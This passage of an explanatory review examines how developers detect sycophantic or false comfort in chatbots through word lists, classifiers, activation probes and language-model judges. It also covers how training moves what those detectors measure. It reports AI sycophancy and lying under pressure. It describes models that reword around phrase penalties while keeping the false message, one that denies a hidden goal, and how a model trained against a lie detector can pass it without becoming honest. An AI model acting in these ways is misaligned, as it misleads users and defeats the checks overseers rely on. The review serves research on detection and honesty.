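*Antislop* (2025) builds a similar profile for each model from the words and phrases the model uses more often than human writers do. Some of these recur across models, so a list made for one model may be of some use on another. But the profiles come from creative writing, and the overused phrases in professional writing would be different. A developer would need to compile a new list for each kind of task as well as each model.

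### Detectors outside the data they learned from

A learned detector can pick up patterns that no keyword list contains, but it can also fail on unfamiliar data. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, using 290,460 replies from 17 models. They asked a model 30 times whether something, such as cleaning up after pets, was good or bad, and kept the topic if at least 80 per cent of the answers matched. In new conversations, the user stated the opposite preference without arguing for it. A reply counted as sycophantic if the model switched sides.

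Jiang and colleagues gave the detectors only the reply and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen sycophantic reply a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. The detector closest to a word list was a classifier that learned weights for words and short sequences of text. It averaged 0.61, ranging from 0.68 on Qwen models to 0.55 on Gemma models. The best language model trained for the task averaged 0.70.

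When the researchers trained a detector on one family of models and tested it on another, its average AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Training on several families at once clearly helped. With the researchers' best method, detectors reached 0.87 on open models from a family left out of training, and 0.79 on OpenAI's GPT models after training only on open models. The gain is hard to measure exactly because these tests used different mixes of models from the one-family experiment.

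Jiang and colleagues also made the test deliberately hard by telling the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed phrases such as "your preference is valid because". A phrase list might do better on ordinary conversations, but only as long as sycophantic replies continue to contain such phrases.

Other researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity instead of its words. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained one probe on replies in which a model gave in to a false claim and another on replies in which it abandoned a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. When they tested each probe on the other kind of sycophancy, performance fell sharply in a Llama model but only slightly in a Gemma model.

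Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds, including empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they failed almost completely on sycophantic lying, in which a model gives one answer on its own and another after a self-described expert disagrees.

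Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes of such failures in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones, but the prompt alone revealed which answers were false, because every false answer followed a role-play prompt. When the researchers put both answers after the same role-play prompt, several probes did much worse, and some fell below chance.

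| Detector and source | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, Jiang and colleagues | Same model family | Other model families | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Llama probe, Baez and colleagues | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Gemma probe, Baez and colleagues | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy | 0.98 | 0.91 |
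| Truth probes, Ying and colleagues | Same kind of statement | Sycophantic lying | above 0.95 | about 0.55 |
| "Did you lie?" probe, von Klinski and colleagues | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | 0.90 | 0.33 |

A further test by von Klinski and colleagues helps to explain the collapse. They asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared the answers "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the false answers that followed the instruction as more truthful, and the exception generally gave reversed scores. The probes had partly learned to detect instruction-following, which usually accompanies truth in their training data, much as the Harvard list partly detected mining companies.

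Better training data can fix some of these problems. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer falsely, so that following instructions no longer coincided with telling the truth. It scored 0.98 in the role-play test where the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.33. Baez and colleagues' Llama probe reached 0.92 on both kinds of sycophancy once they trained it on both.

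### How training changes what the list measures

A developer usually checks a keyword list on the current model's replies, then uses the list to train the model, which changes how it replies. The new replies are a new domain, even if the users and their questions stay the same.

The effect seems to extend beyond wording to models' internal activity. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into a chatbot. In two Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before post-training, but 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one afterwards. Post-training seems to have made the models' internal activity during sycophantic lying less like their activity for other falsehoods. The experiment covers post-training as a whole, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one reward.

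With a phrase penalty, some checks can miss the change entirely. In the example of Colin, 12 of every 36 flagged replies were dishonest before training, a precision of one in three. The penalty makes both the honest and the dishonest flagged replies rarer by the same factor, so the precision does not change. A developer who reads a sample of flagged replies before and after training will think the list works as well as ever, although it now catches far fewer dishonest replies.

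Precision can also fall if another part of the training succeeds. Suppose the developer also rewards factual accuracy, and the model learns to say "it wasn't your fault" only to people like Ruth, for whom it is true. Every remaining match is then a false alarm, so the same list and penalty now only discourage the model from saying something true.

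## False alarms on comfort that is true

People offering false comfort use the same words as an honest friend, because those are the words people find consoling. This makes false comfort harder to detect with a word list than cursing. Whether comfort is true depends on the facts of the case, and which facts matter depends on the phrase.

### What would make each phrase true

"It wasn't your fault" can mean that a person did not cause a harm, or that they don't deserve blame for it. Both are true of Ruth. At most the second is true of Colin, and he asked about the cause, so the sentence misleads him. The sentence would be easier to defend if he had asked whether he was a terrible person for waiting, especially if the reply also told him that an earlier operation would have saved the dog. A reader needs both the vet's report and Colin's question to judge the sentence.

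"You're right" is honest when the user's claim is true and the model has grounds for thinking so. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives a dishonest example, in which a model says this to a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. A model should use the same phrase when a user has caught it in a real mistake.

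The right answer can also change during a conversation. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) describes a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. Replying "You're right" would be unfounded if the missed deadline were the only evidence, but honest once the lead produced a verified message in which the colleague admitted missing it on purpose. Models seem to distinguish the two cases internally, even when the words are identical. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that genuine and sycophantic agreement lie along distinct directions in a model's internal activity.

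"That makes sense" is hard to judge because "that" can refer to a feeling or a belief. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) classes the phrase as validation, a statement that acknowledges or affirms someone's feelings or experience. The scoring guide in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) limits emotional validation to feelings and excludes the facts, who was right, and the person's worth. By that standard, a chatbot can honestly tell the team lead that their frustration makes sense, but not that their suspicion of sabotage does. If the lead expresses both in one message, "that makes sense" on its own could easily be read as agreement with the suspicion.

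"It will get easier" is a prediction, so nobody can check it when the model makes it. It is honest if the model has good grounds for it at the time, even if things turn out badly. Ruth's grief will probably ease, as most people's does. But if a woman caring for a father with advancing dementia asks whether looking after him will get easier, the likely answer is no, because he will need more care. Even for Ruth, "it usually gets easier" would be more accurate, because the model can't know that it will.

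### Seven false alarms for every correct flag

A keyword list can catch most false comfort and still be wrong about most of the replies it flags. Suppose 5 per cent of a chatbot's 10,000 comforting replies are dishonest, and the list flags 80 per cent of the dishonest replies and 30 per cent of the honest ones. It would then flag 400 dishonest replies and 2,850 honest ones.

| Comforting replies | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
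|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Honest | 2,850 | 6,650 | 9,500 |
| Total | 3,250 | 6,750 | 10,000 |

The list's precision is 400/3,250, or about 12 per cent. For every dishonest reply it flags, it also flags about seven honest ones. The general rule is

odds that a flagged reply is dishonest = odds that any reply is dishonest × t/f

where t is the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Here the odds are 1/19 × 0.8/0.3, or about 0.14. The list multiplies the odds by 2.7, but they start so low that most flags are still false alarms.

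Adding phrases to catch more dishonest replies would hardly help. Even if the list caught all 500 dishonest replies with no new false alarms, only 15 per cent of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the original list would have to flag no more than 4.2 per cent of honest replies.

A penalty based on this list would still reduce dishonesty, since t is well above f. With an unlimited penalty, the dishonest share would fall from 5 to 1.5 per cent. That reduction might be worth suppressing 30 per cent of the honest comfort if the false comfort consists of telling people with chest pain that they needn't see a doctor. Suppressing that comfort is harder to justify when the model is talking to bereaved pet owners, most of whom did nothing wrong.

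Testing the list on deliberately difficult conversations would understate the share of its flags that are false alarms. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 390 scenarios to provoke sycophancy, and five of the eight models they tested failed in roughly half of them or more. If half of all replies were dishonest, a list with the same error rates would have a precision of 73 per cent. A developer who relied on that figure would greatly overestimate the list's precision in ordinary conversations, where dishonest comfort is presumably much rarer.

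### What toxicity filters did to harmless text

The 30 per cent false positive rate above is invented, but researchers have spent years measuring similar false alarms in toxicity filters, which are programs that look for abusive text. Many of these filters have flagged harmless text by or about minority groups.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review earlier findings. In 2018 Dixon and colleagues showed that models could wrongly learn to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity when those terms appeared disproportionately in abusive training examples. A year later, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In 2021 Dias Oliva and colleagues ran the tweets of prominent American drag queens through a widely used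 toxicity-scoring service. It rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because it scored friendly mock insults as real ones.

HateCheck, a set of test sentences published in 2021, shows how high the false positive rate can be. Some of its sentences use a slur to attack people, while others use the same word in solidarity, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Its developers tested four systems, two of them commercial, which wrongly flagged 60 to 82 per cent of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs but made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues think the difference arose because the systems had seen plenty of harmless swearing in training but few friendly uses of slurs.

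Training a language model on filtered text can also change what a detector flags in its output. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that the word "gay" appeared in 0.7 per cent of a standard model's outputs but in 4.1 per cent of those a toxicity classifier flagged. For a model trained on heavily filtered text, it appeared in 30.2 per cent of flagged outputs. One of the researchers read 50 of these texts and judged 32 per cent to be false alarms and 34 per cent to be toxic, but was unsure about the rest.

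Newer filters still make these mistakes. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that a toxicity model flagged harmless text in African American English more often than harmless text in standard English, at every threshold the researcher set. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword lexicon to two current models built for moderation. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse at ranking harmful messages above harmless lookalikes than a native speaker was at telling them apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Roman alphabet.

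Sabadin and colleagues also give an example much like Ruth and Colin's. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is alarming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but harmless when the sender is an older sibling planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset that contains such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams.

Giving people more context reduced the false alarms. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its author's likely dialect. For comforting replies, the equivalent would be to give readers the vet's report.

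### When a measure counts empathy as sycophancy

Even a better detector than a word list needs a definition of sycophancy, and researchers disagree about whether comforting someone counts.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the self-image a person wants others to accept. For validation, one of its four measures, a language model judges whether each reply validates the user's emotions or perspective. The score is the chatbot's rate of validation minus the rate in human answers. On 3,027 requests for advice, chatbots validated the user 72 per cent of the time and people 22 per cent, an average score of 50 points.

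This measure counts some harmless kindness as sycophantic. One reply it flags is DeepSeek's answer to a mother with a baby who asks how to be more confident when making friends. A human answer suggests a mother-and-baby group, while DeepSeek begins by telling her that what she feels is "completely normal". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that affirmation can be helpful in this case and that its value depends heavily on context. They therefore also tested models on 2,000 posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, where validation is harder to defend. The models again validated the user about 50 points more often than people did.

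The human answers used for comparison were crowdsourced, and a stranger giving quick advice online may offer less comfort than a friend or a nurse would. Part of the 50-point gap could therefore reflect who gave the human answers rather than excessive validation by chatbots.

Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, object that Cheng and colleagues derived their categories from theory without checking whether people see them as distinct. They had 877 participants read conversations and rate the chatbot, then used statistical analysis of which ratings went together to build an eight-item scale. Its three parts are uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, none of which is emotional validation. But participants who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic, and Rehani and colleagues suggest that chatbots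 may be sycophantic because of the warmth people want from them. The scale measures how a reply comes across, so it can't show whether the reply is true.

Pulipaka and colleagues object that counting acknowledgement as sycophancy encourages developers to make models cold, and they score sycophancy separately from what they call calibrated validation. A reply fails on sycophancy if its judgements follow the user's wishes instead of the evidence. It fails on calibrated validation if it ignores or misrepresents the user's feelings, or overrides the user's choices. A reply that acknowledges the team lead's frustration and also explains that a missed deadline doesn't prove sabotage passes both tests.

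Clinicians who assessed chatbots for *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) were also divided. One thought affirming the client's view was helpful and necessary in the situation. Others objected to a system that affirms people by default, because it never challenges their thinking. They generally accepted agreement as a first step but wanted the conversation to move beyond it.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates warranted from excessive praise. Depending on the model, 19.5 to 44.0 per cent of responses praised the user's insight, and 17.2 to 43.0 per cent did so excessively. Praise for achievements appeared in 13.0 to 22.9 per cent of responses but was excessive in only 4.2 to 5.0 per cent. A list limited to phrases such as "what a brilliant insight" might therefore cause fewer false alarms than one that also included "well done".

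*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that researchers must first specify where legitimate support ends and sycophancy begins, because better detectors can't settle it. One way is to ask whether a comforting reply endorses anything the evidence doesn't support. By that definition, telling the mother that her nerves are normal is honest comfort, though it may not help her.

### Warmer models and factual errors

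Comforting language may still be related to accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warmer models' error rate was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. Sad people often need comfort, so the result is worrying for anyone who builds a chatbot to support them.

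Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models gave shorter replies, but the gap was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Instructing models to be warm, without any training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

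Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth makes models less accurate. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warmer versions. The original replies often lowered scores as much as the warm ones did. Llama's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either set. DeepSeek's trivia score fell by 14 points with the original replies and by 5 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between the long, casual conversations used for training and the short factual questions used for testing.

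The two sets of results may be compatible, because the cold-style control used larger models, which may lose less from being trained on casual conversations. Shi and colleagues also found evidence against warmth. In a second experiment, they matched the training examples to the tests, which mostly protected the models' accuracy. But training the three models to be warm on every subject still lowered their scores by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When the researchers varied the tone to suit the subject, one model's score rose by 20 points and the others' fell by 8 and 6.

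Even if warmth causes errors, comforting words are a weak sign of them. Suppose an original model gets 15 per cent of answers wrong and its warm version 22.4 per cent, about the average gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found. If a dataset contains equal numbers of answers from both, and every warm answer contains a listed phrase but no other answer does, the list flags 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 48 per cent of the right ones. Of the answers it flags, 78 per cent are correct. Deleting every flagged answer would lower the error rate from 18.7 to 15 per cent.

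This example favours the list, because real phrases would not separate the two models so neatly. The experiments also compared whole models, so they don't show that a single model's comforting replies are wrong more often than its other replies. They do give developers a reason to test a model's accuracy after making it warmer, particularly with users who are upset. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training that rewards warmth and accuracy together.

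### What happens when developers over-correct

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model's replies less warm. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found this effect after adjusting models' internal activity to make them less sycophantic. Making the models warmer at the same time did not fully undo it, even after the researchers removed the overlap between the two adjustments. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that suppressing sycophancy can also make models worse at changing their minds when they should.

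When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating, the models stopped affirming users even when affirmation was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't solve this, because the models then applied the instruction to nearly every request or to almost none.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in simulated ten-turn conversations. With ordinary instructions, seven of the models were rarely cold, failing the validation test in at most 5.5 per cent of the scenarios designed for it. When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic but failed the validation test more often.

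| Model | Sycophancy failures, ordinary instructions | Sycophancy failures, accuracy first | Validation failures, ordinary instructions | Validation failures, accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

About half of the new validation failures were severe. For example, the reply could have been written for anyone, or the model ignored the user's feelings again after the user repeated them. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen only improvement.

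However, a model can become less sycophantic without becoming colder. When Pulipaka and colleagues used another set of instructions, which asked for firm judgements and proportionate warmth, Gemini's sycophancy failures fell to 24.9 per cent and GPT-6-Astra's to 8.2 per cent, with no increase in validation failures. The researchers had tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

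ChatGPT's users have complained about both excessive flattery and coldness. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 and released GPT-5 that August. The Star's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* (2025), an opinion piece, called the new tone "frostier" and quoted a user who had relied on the earlier version's warmth during very hard times.

Complaints about GPT-5.2 Instant were nearly the reverse. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, users who only wanted information objected to replies that told them "you're not broken", "take a breath" or "stop spiraling". Some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.3 Instant, and Samaa TV's *OpenAI finally fixes ChatGPT’s annoying calm down tone* quotes the company's announcement that the new model "reduces the cringe".

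In a post on OpenAI's forum, *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, a user objected to "forced phrases" such as "I understand why you think that way". In another thread, *ChatGPT Needs to Stop Simulating Empathy by Overwriting the User’s Voice*, a user wanted friendly replies but did not want the chatbot to describe their experience for them. Posts like these show what annoys some people, but not how many. Formulaic comfort can also be popular, as the title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* shows.

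A phrase penalty can suppress wording that some users would welcome, although it might seem better suited to these complaints than to false comfort because users objected to the wording itself. "Stop spiraling" is rarely helpful, but "you're not broken" is grating mainly when the user never suggested that they were. Someone who writes "I feel broken" after losing a job might be glad to read it, and the penalty would make the model less likely to say it to them too.

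## How writers and models reword around a list

A model that loses points for "it wasn't your fault" can still use words that aren't on the list to tell Colin that the delay made no difference. A person whose writing is scored by a program can do the same. When a score depends on particular words, the easiest way to improve it is usually to change those words and keep the message.

### Why the words change before the message

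Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, describe this trade-off for companies whose reports investors read by computer. In a simplified version of their model, a company decides how much rosier to make its wording than the facts justify. If a is that amount, the company's net gain is

b·a − c·a²

where b is what it gains from a better score, for example through a higher share price, and c reflects the cost of misleading people, such as lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The best choice is a = b/(2c), so companies reword more when they have more to gain and less when misleading people costs more.

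A language model can come to reword without any such calculation. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give Colin each of three replies, and raters slightly prefer reassurance. The table shows the best policy when λ and β are both 0.5 and the first reply contains one listed phrase.

| Reply to Colin | Score, no penalty | Share, no penalty | Score with penalty | Share with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
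| "It wasn't your fault, and two days made no difference." | 2.0 | 45.7% | 1.5 | 23.7% |
| "Nothing you did could have changed this." | 1.9 | 37.4% | 1.9 | 52.7% |
| "An earlier operation would have saved him." | 1.5 | 16.8% | 1.5 | 23.7% |

The first reply's share falls by 22 percentage points, but the other false reply's share rises by 15, so false comfort falls only from 83 to 76 per cent. This happens because the model loses a tenth of a point for rewording the false comfort and half a point for telling the truth. Skaf and colleagues (2025) found that models penalised for particular strings in their written reasoning replaced the strings and kept the same method.

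### Company reports after the 2011 word list

The best large-scale evidence of people rewording around a list comes from American company reports. Public companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online and for years also released logs of who downloaded them. Cao and colleagues used these logs to study 359,819 filings from 2003 to 2016. They counted a download as a machine's if the same internet address requested more than 50 companies' filings in a day, or if the logs identified a web crawler. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 (39 per cent of all downloads) in 2003 to 165 million (78 per cent) in 2016.

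Loughran and McDonald's finance word list, published in 2011, became a leading tool for programs that score the tone of reports. Some executives took notice of these programs. Luke Ellis, head of the investment firm Man Group, was coached to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

Events such as the financial crisis also affected how companies wrote, so comparing reports from before and after 2011 would not show whether the list changed them. Cao and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. For example, negative words might fall from 170 to 150 per 10,000 at companies with many machine readers, and from 165 to 155 at companies with few. If the first group would otherwise have changed by as much as the second, machine readers account for 10 of its drop of 20.

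The actual analysis used the number of machine downloads instead of two groups:

negative words = β₁ · (D × after) + β₂ · D + controls + company + year

Here D is the logarithm of the average machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters, and "after" is 1 for filings from 2012 onwards and 0 for those before 2011. The researchers left out filings from 2011. The controls include ordinary downloads, company size, profitability and recent share returns. The company terms account for lasting differences between companies, and the year terms account for changes that affect all of them. β₁ measures how much the link between machine downloads and negative words changed after the list came out.

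The table shows the estimates converted to words per 10,000 for a company with nearly six times as many machine downloads, an increase of one standard deviation.

| Type of word | Average per 10,000 words | Change after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, finance list | 163 | −9 |
| Negative, older Harvard list | 404 | +5 |
| Related to litigation | 97 | −10 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 143 | −4 |
| Weak modal, such as "possibly" and "could" | 52 | −6 |
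| Strong modal, such as "always" and "must" | 30 | −1 |

The drop in negative words from the finance list is about 5 per cent of the average. When the researchers compared companies within the same industry instead of tracking each company over time, the drop was 11 words and the rise in Harvard words was no longer statistically significant. Companies with more machine readers did not cut back on Harvard words in either analysis.

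Cao and colleagues see the rise in Harvard words as a sign that companies replaced newly listed words with synonyms. The Harvard and finance lists share many words, and dropping a shared word lowers both counts. Companies must therefore have avoided mainly words that are only on the finance list, or added enough other Harvard words to offset the shared ones they dropped.

The last four rows come from other lists that Loughran and McDonald published in the same paper. The drop in weak modals is relevant to honesty because a company that removes such words without learning anything new sounds surer than it should, like the model that stopped saying "probably". But companies with more machine readers already used fewer weak modals before 2011, so the list can't be the only reason.

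### Whether the news itself improved

The design relies on companies with many and few machine readers changing in the same way if the list had not existed. To check this, Cao and colleagues compared the third of filings with the most expected machine readers and the third with the fewest. For each group, they tracked the finance-list rate minus the Harvard rate. This difference moved together in the two groups until 2011, then fell in the heavily read group relative to the other. The paper that introduced the list had been online since 2009, so some companies could have reacted early, but it had only ten citations before 2011.

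A more serious alternative explanation is that the heavily read companies had less bad news. Among the words found only on the finance list, those that declined most included "restatement", "misstatement", "restructuring" and "alleged". A company that has misstated nothing has little reason to write "misstatement". Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with controls for misstatements pursued by the SEC, bankruptcies and forced departures of chief executives. The estimated gap between the two lists hardly changed, from −0.079 to −0.078.

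Changes in these major events therefore don't explain the result. Changes in smaller bad news might, because the study did not compare how different companies described the same event. The Harvard count is some evidence against this, since better news should reduce negative words of every kind. But the evidence is weak, because most of that list's matches are ordinary business words that appear in good years and bad.

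The shift away from finance-list words also varied with its gains and costs as the model predicts, which is further evidence of deliberate rewording. It was about a third larger among companies that most needed to raise money, and 40 per cent smaller in the industries most exposed to lawsuits. The first difference is only weakly significant, but good news is unlikely to have followed the same pattern by coincidence.

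The finance list also became worse at predicting share returns after 2011. This may be because companies were avoiding its words, but published signals often weaken anyway once investors trade on them.

### Restricted tags on Instagram

Social media users have an even stronger reason to reword, because a platform can hide their posts from the people they want to reach. In 2012 Instagram restricted tags that communities promoting eating disorders used to find one another. Users could still post the banned tags, but the tags no longer appeared in searches. Other tags stayed searchable but carried a warning and links to help.

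Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports on a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users largely stopped using the banned tags, so a count of those tags alone would have made the ban look successful. But they had switched to slightly altered versions, on average about 40 for each of the 17 restricted tags. Posts with the new tags received 15 to 30 per cent more likes and comments than posts with the originals, and more often discussed self-harm and isolation.

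The restrictions clearly changed the vocabulary, but their effect on the community is harder to judge. The people who adopted the new tags may have been its most committed members, who would have attracted more responses under any tag. The higher engagement doesn't prove that the policy backfired, because there was no similar, unrestricted community for comparison. The researchers suggested keeping the terms searchable and showing anyone who selected one links to organisations that offer help.

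### When listed words earn a bonus

Rewarding words can distort a model's language as much as penalising them. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to watch a short video and name the person's emotions in any words it liked. The reward compared its answer with labels chosen by people. So that the model would not lose points for writing "joyful" where a person had written "happy", the scoring method first sorted words with similar meanings into groups. It then calculated

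score = 2·P·R / (P + R)

where P is the share of the groups in the model's answer that match the human labels, and R is the share of the groups in the human labels that the model found.

Suppose the human labels are "happy" and "surprised". The answer "happy" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. "Happy, joyful, cheerful" gets the same score if all three words belong to one group. Adding a word from a new group raises the score to 1 if it matches "surprised" and lowers it to 0.5 if it doesn't. Guessing therefore raises the expected score when the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

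The trained model produced long strings of emotion words, many of them redundant, so Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks when the answer contains more emotion words than the human labels do. They tried three versions of this factor, which equal 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61 when the answer has six emotion words and the human labels have three.

All three versions of the length penalty stopped the overlong answers, although the strictest also made the reward deteriorate. On the main test, the model scored 68.4 without a penalty and between 67.6 and 68.1 with one. A comparable model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.8, so most of the improvement did not depend on the overlong answers.

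A developer who wants a more honest chatbot might similarly offer a bonus for phrases such as "I could be wrong". If the bonus and β are both 0.5, each phrase multiplies the odds of a reply by 2.7, and four phrases multiply them by 55. Unlike a penalty, which has no further effect once the phrases are gone, a bonus keeps growing with every repetition. Lian and colleagues could limit the repetition because they could estimate from the human labels roughly how many words each video needed. Expressions of doubt have no such target number, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the model should be.

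### When rewording is harmless or the aim

Some rewording does no harm. Cao and colleagues found that companies with more machine readers also made their reports easier for software to process, for example by marking tables clearly. An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in their measure of machine readability. They consider this adaptation harmless or even welcome because it makes the same figures easier to extract.

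When a developer objects only to the words themselves, as with cursing, rewording is all they want. The same is true if users find "stop spiraling" grating and the model learns to suggest a short break instead.

Rewording a penalised phrase preserves its message, so it defeats the purpose of the penalty only when the message is false. If a penalty on "it wasn't your fault" led the model to tell Ruth "The cancer had already spread, so an earlier visit would not have helped", the rewording could even be an improvement, because she would get the same comfort along with the reason for it. But if the model told Colin that an earlier visit would not have helped, he would be as misled as before.

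A developer can find out which has happened by comparing hand-labelled samples of replies from before and after training. If the listed phrases have nearly vanished but the replies would mislead users like Colin as often as before, the model has only changed its wording.

### Why a longer list does not settle the matter

On Instagram, adding the new wordings to the list would have meant replacing 17 entries with nearly 700, and users could have invented more. False comfort is harder to catch with a list than tags are. Altered tags had to resemble the originals so that other people could find them, but only Colin has to understand the reply he receives, so it need not share any words with a listed phrase.

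Longer lists also catch more honest replies. In the earlier example of four kinds of reply to Colin, an unlimited penalty left 8 dishonest replies for every 56 honest ones, so 12.5 per cent were dishonest. Suppose the developer adds phrases that match half of the remaining dishonest replies and a quarter of the honest ones. That leaves 4 dishonest replies and 42 honest ones, so 8.7 per cent are dishonest.

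The next additions to the list have to be more ordinary phrases, such as "could have changed", which honest replies use as often as dishonest ones. If they match half of the remaining replies of each kind, 2 dishonest and 21 honest replies are left, and the dishonest share is still 8.7 per cent. The list has now suppressed 59 of the original 80 honest replies. This calculation assumes that the model learns no new wordings, so real results could be worse.

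Keeping the list secret wouldn't help much either. Companies could read the finance list, but a model in training can learn to avoid a phrase from its scores alone.

Writers still have an incentive to reword when a more capable program replaces the list. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that reads whole sentences. Cao and colleagues found that companies whose investors had more AI expertise then reduced the share of sentences in their annual reports that a financial version of BERT classed as negative. The evidence is thinner than for the 2011 list because it covers only one year after the release. The version used for scoring also dates from 2020, so companies could not have tested their drafts on it. Still, a company that wants a better score has reason to adapt to whatever program investors use, and a model trained against a lie detector may likewise learn to pass it without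 becoming honest.

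## Classifiers and language-model judges in place of a list

A developer can replace a word list with a better detector. The main candidates are a text classifier, a probe on the model's internal activations, and a language model that acts as a judge. All three can use more information than whether a phrase is present, but training still pushes the model to improve its score.

### What each detector takes in

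A text classifier learns from labelled examples which features are more common in dishonest text. It can learn combinations of words, so it could pass "you did everything you could" when that phrase follows "it would not be honest to say". If the developer also gives it the user's message and the vet's report, it could learn to pass "It wasn't your fault" for Ruth, whose dog was beyond saving, and flag it for Colin, whose dog would have survived an earlier operation. But it needs many labelled examples of such contrasts, and people can seldom tell why it flagged a particular reply.

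A probe takes in activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. The simplest kind is a logistic regression:

p(dishonest) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer and position, w holds a learned weight for each of them, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Activations can contain information that the reply does not. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reviews studies in which probes recovered the truth from a model's activations when its output was false, both when the model was following an instruction to lie and when it had made something up.

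Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, showed this with two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had acquired the goal in training, so only its denial was a lie. With the models' written reasoning removed, a judge that read only the text could have done no better than guess. The researchers' probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

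A language-model judge reads a conversation and answers a question about it, such as whether the reply contradicts the vet's report. It needs no labelled examples and can apply general knowledge, for instance that a blocked intestine is an emergency. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, lists the judge's use of context and its own knowledge as strengths. That knowledge served as a stand-in for what the tested model knew.

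### When the facts are not in the conversation

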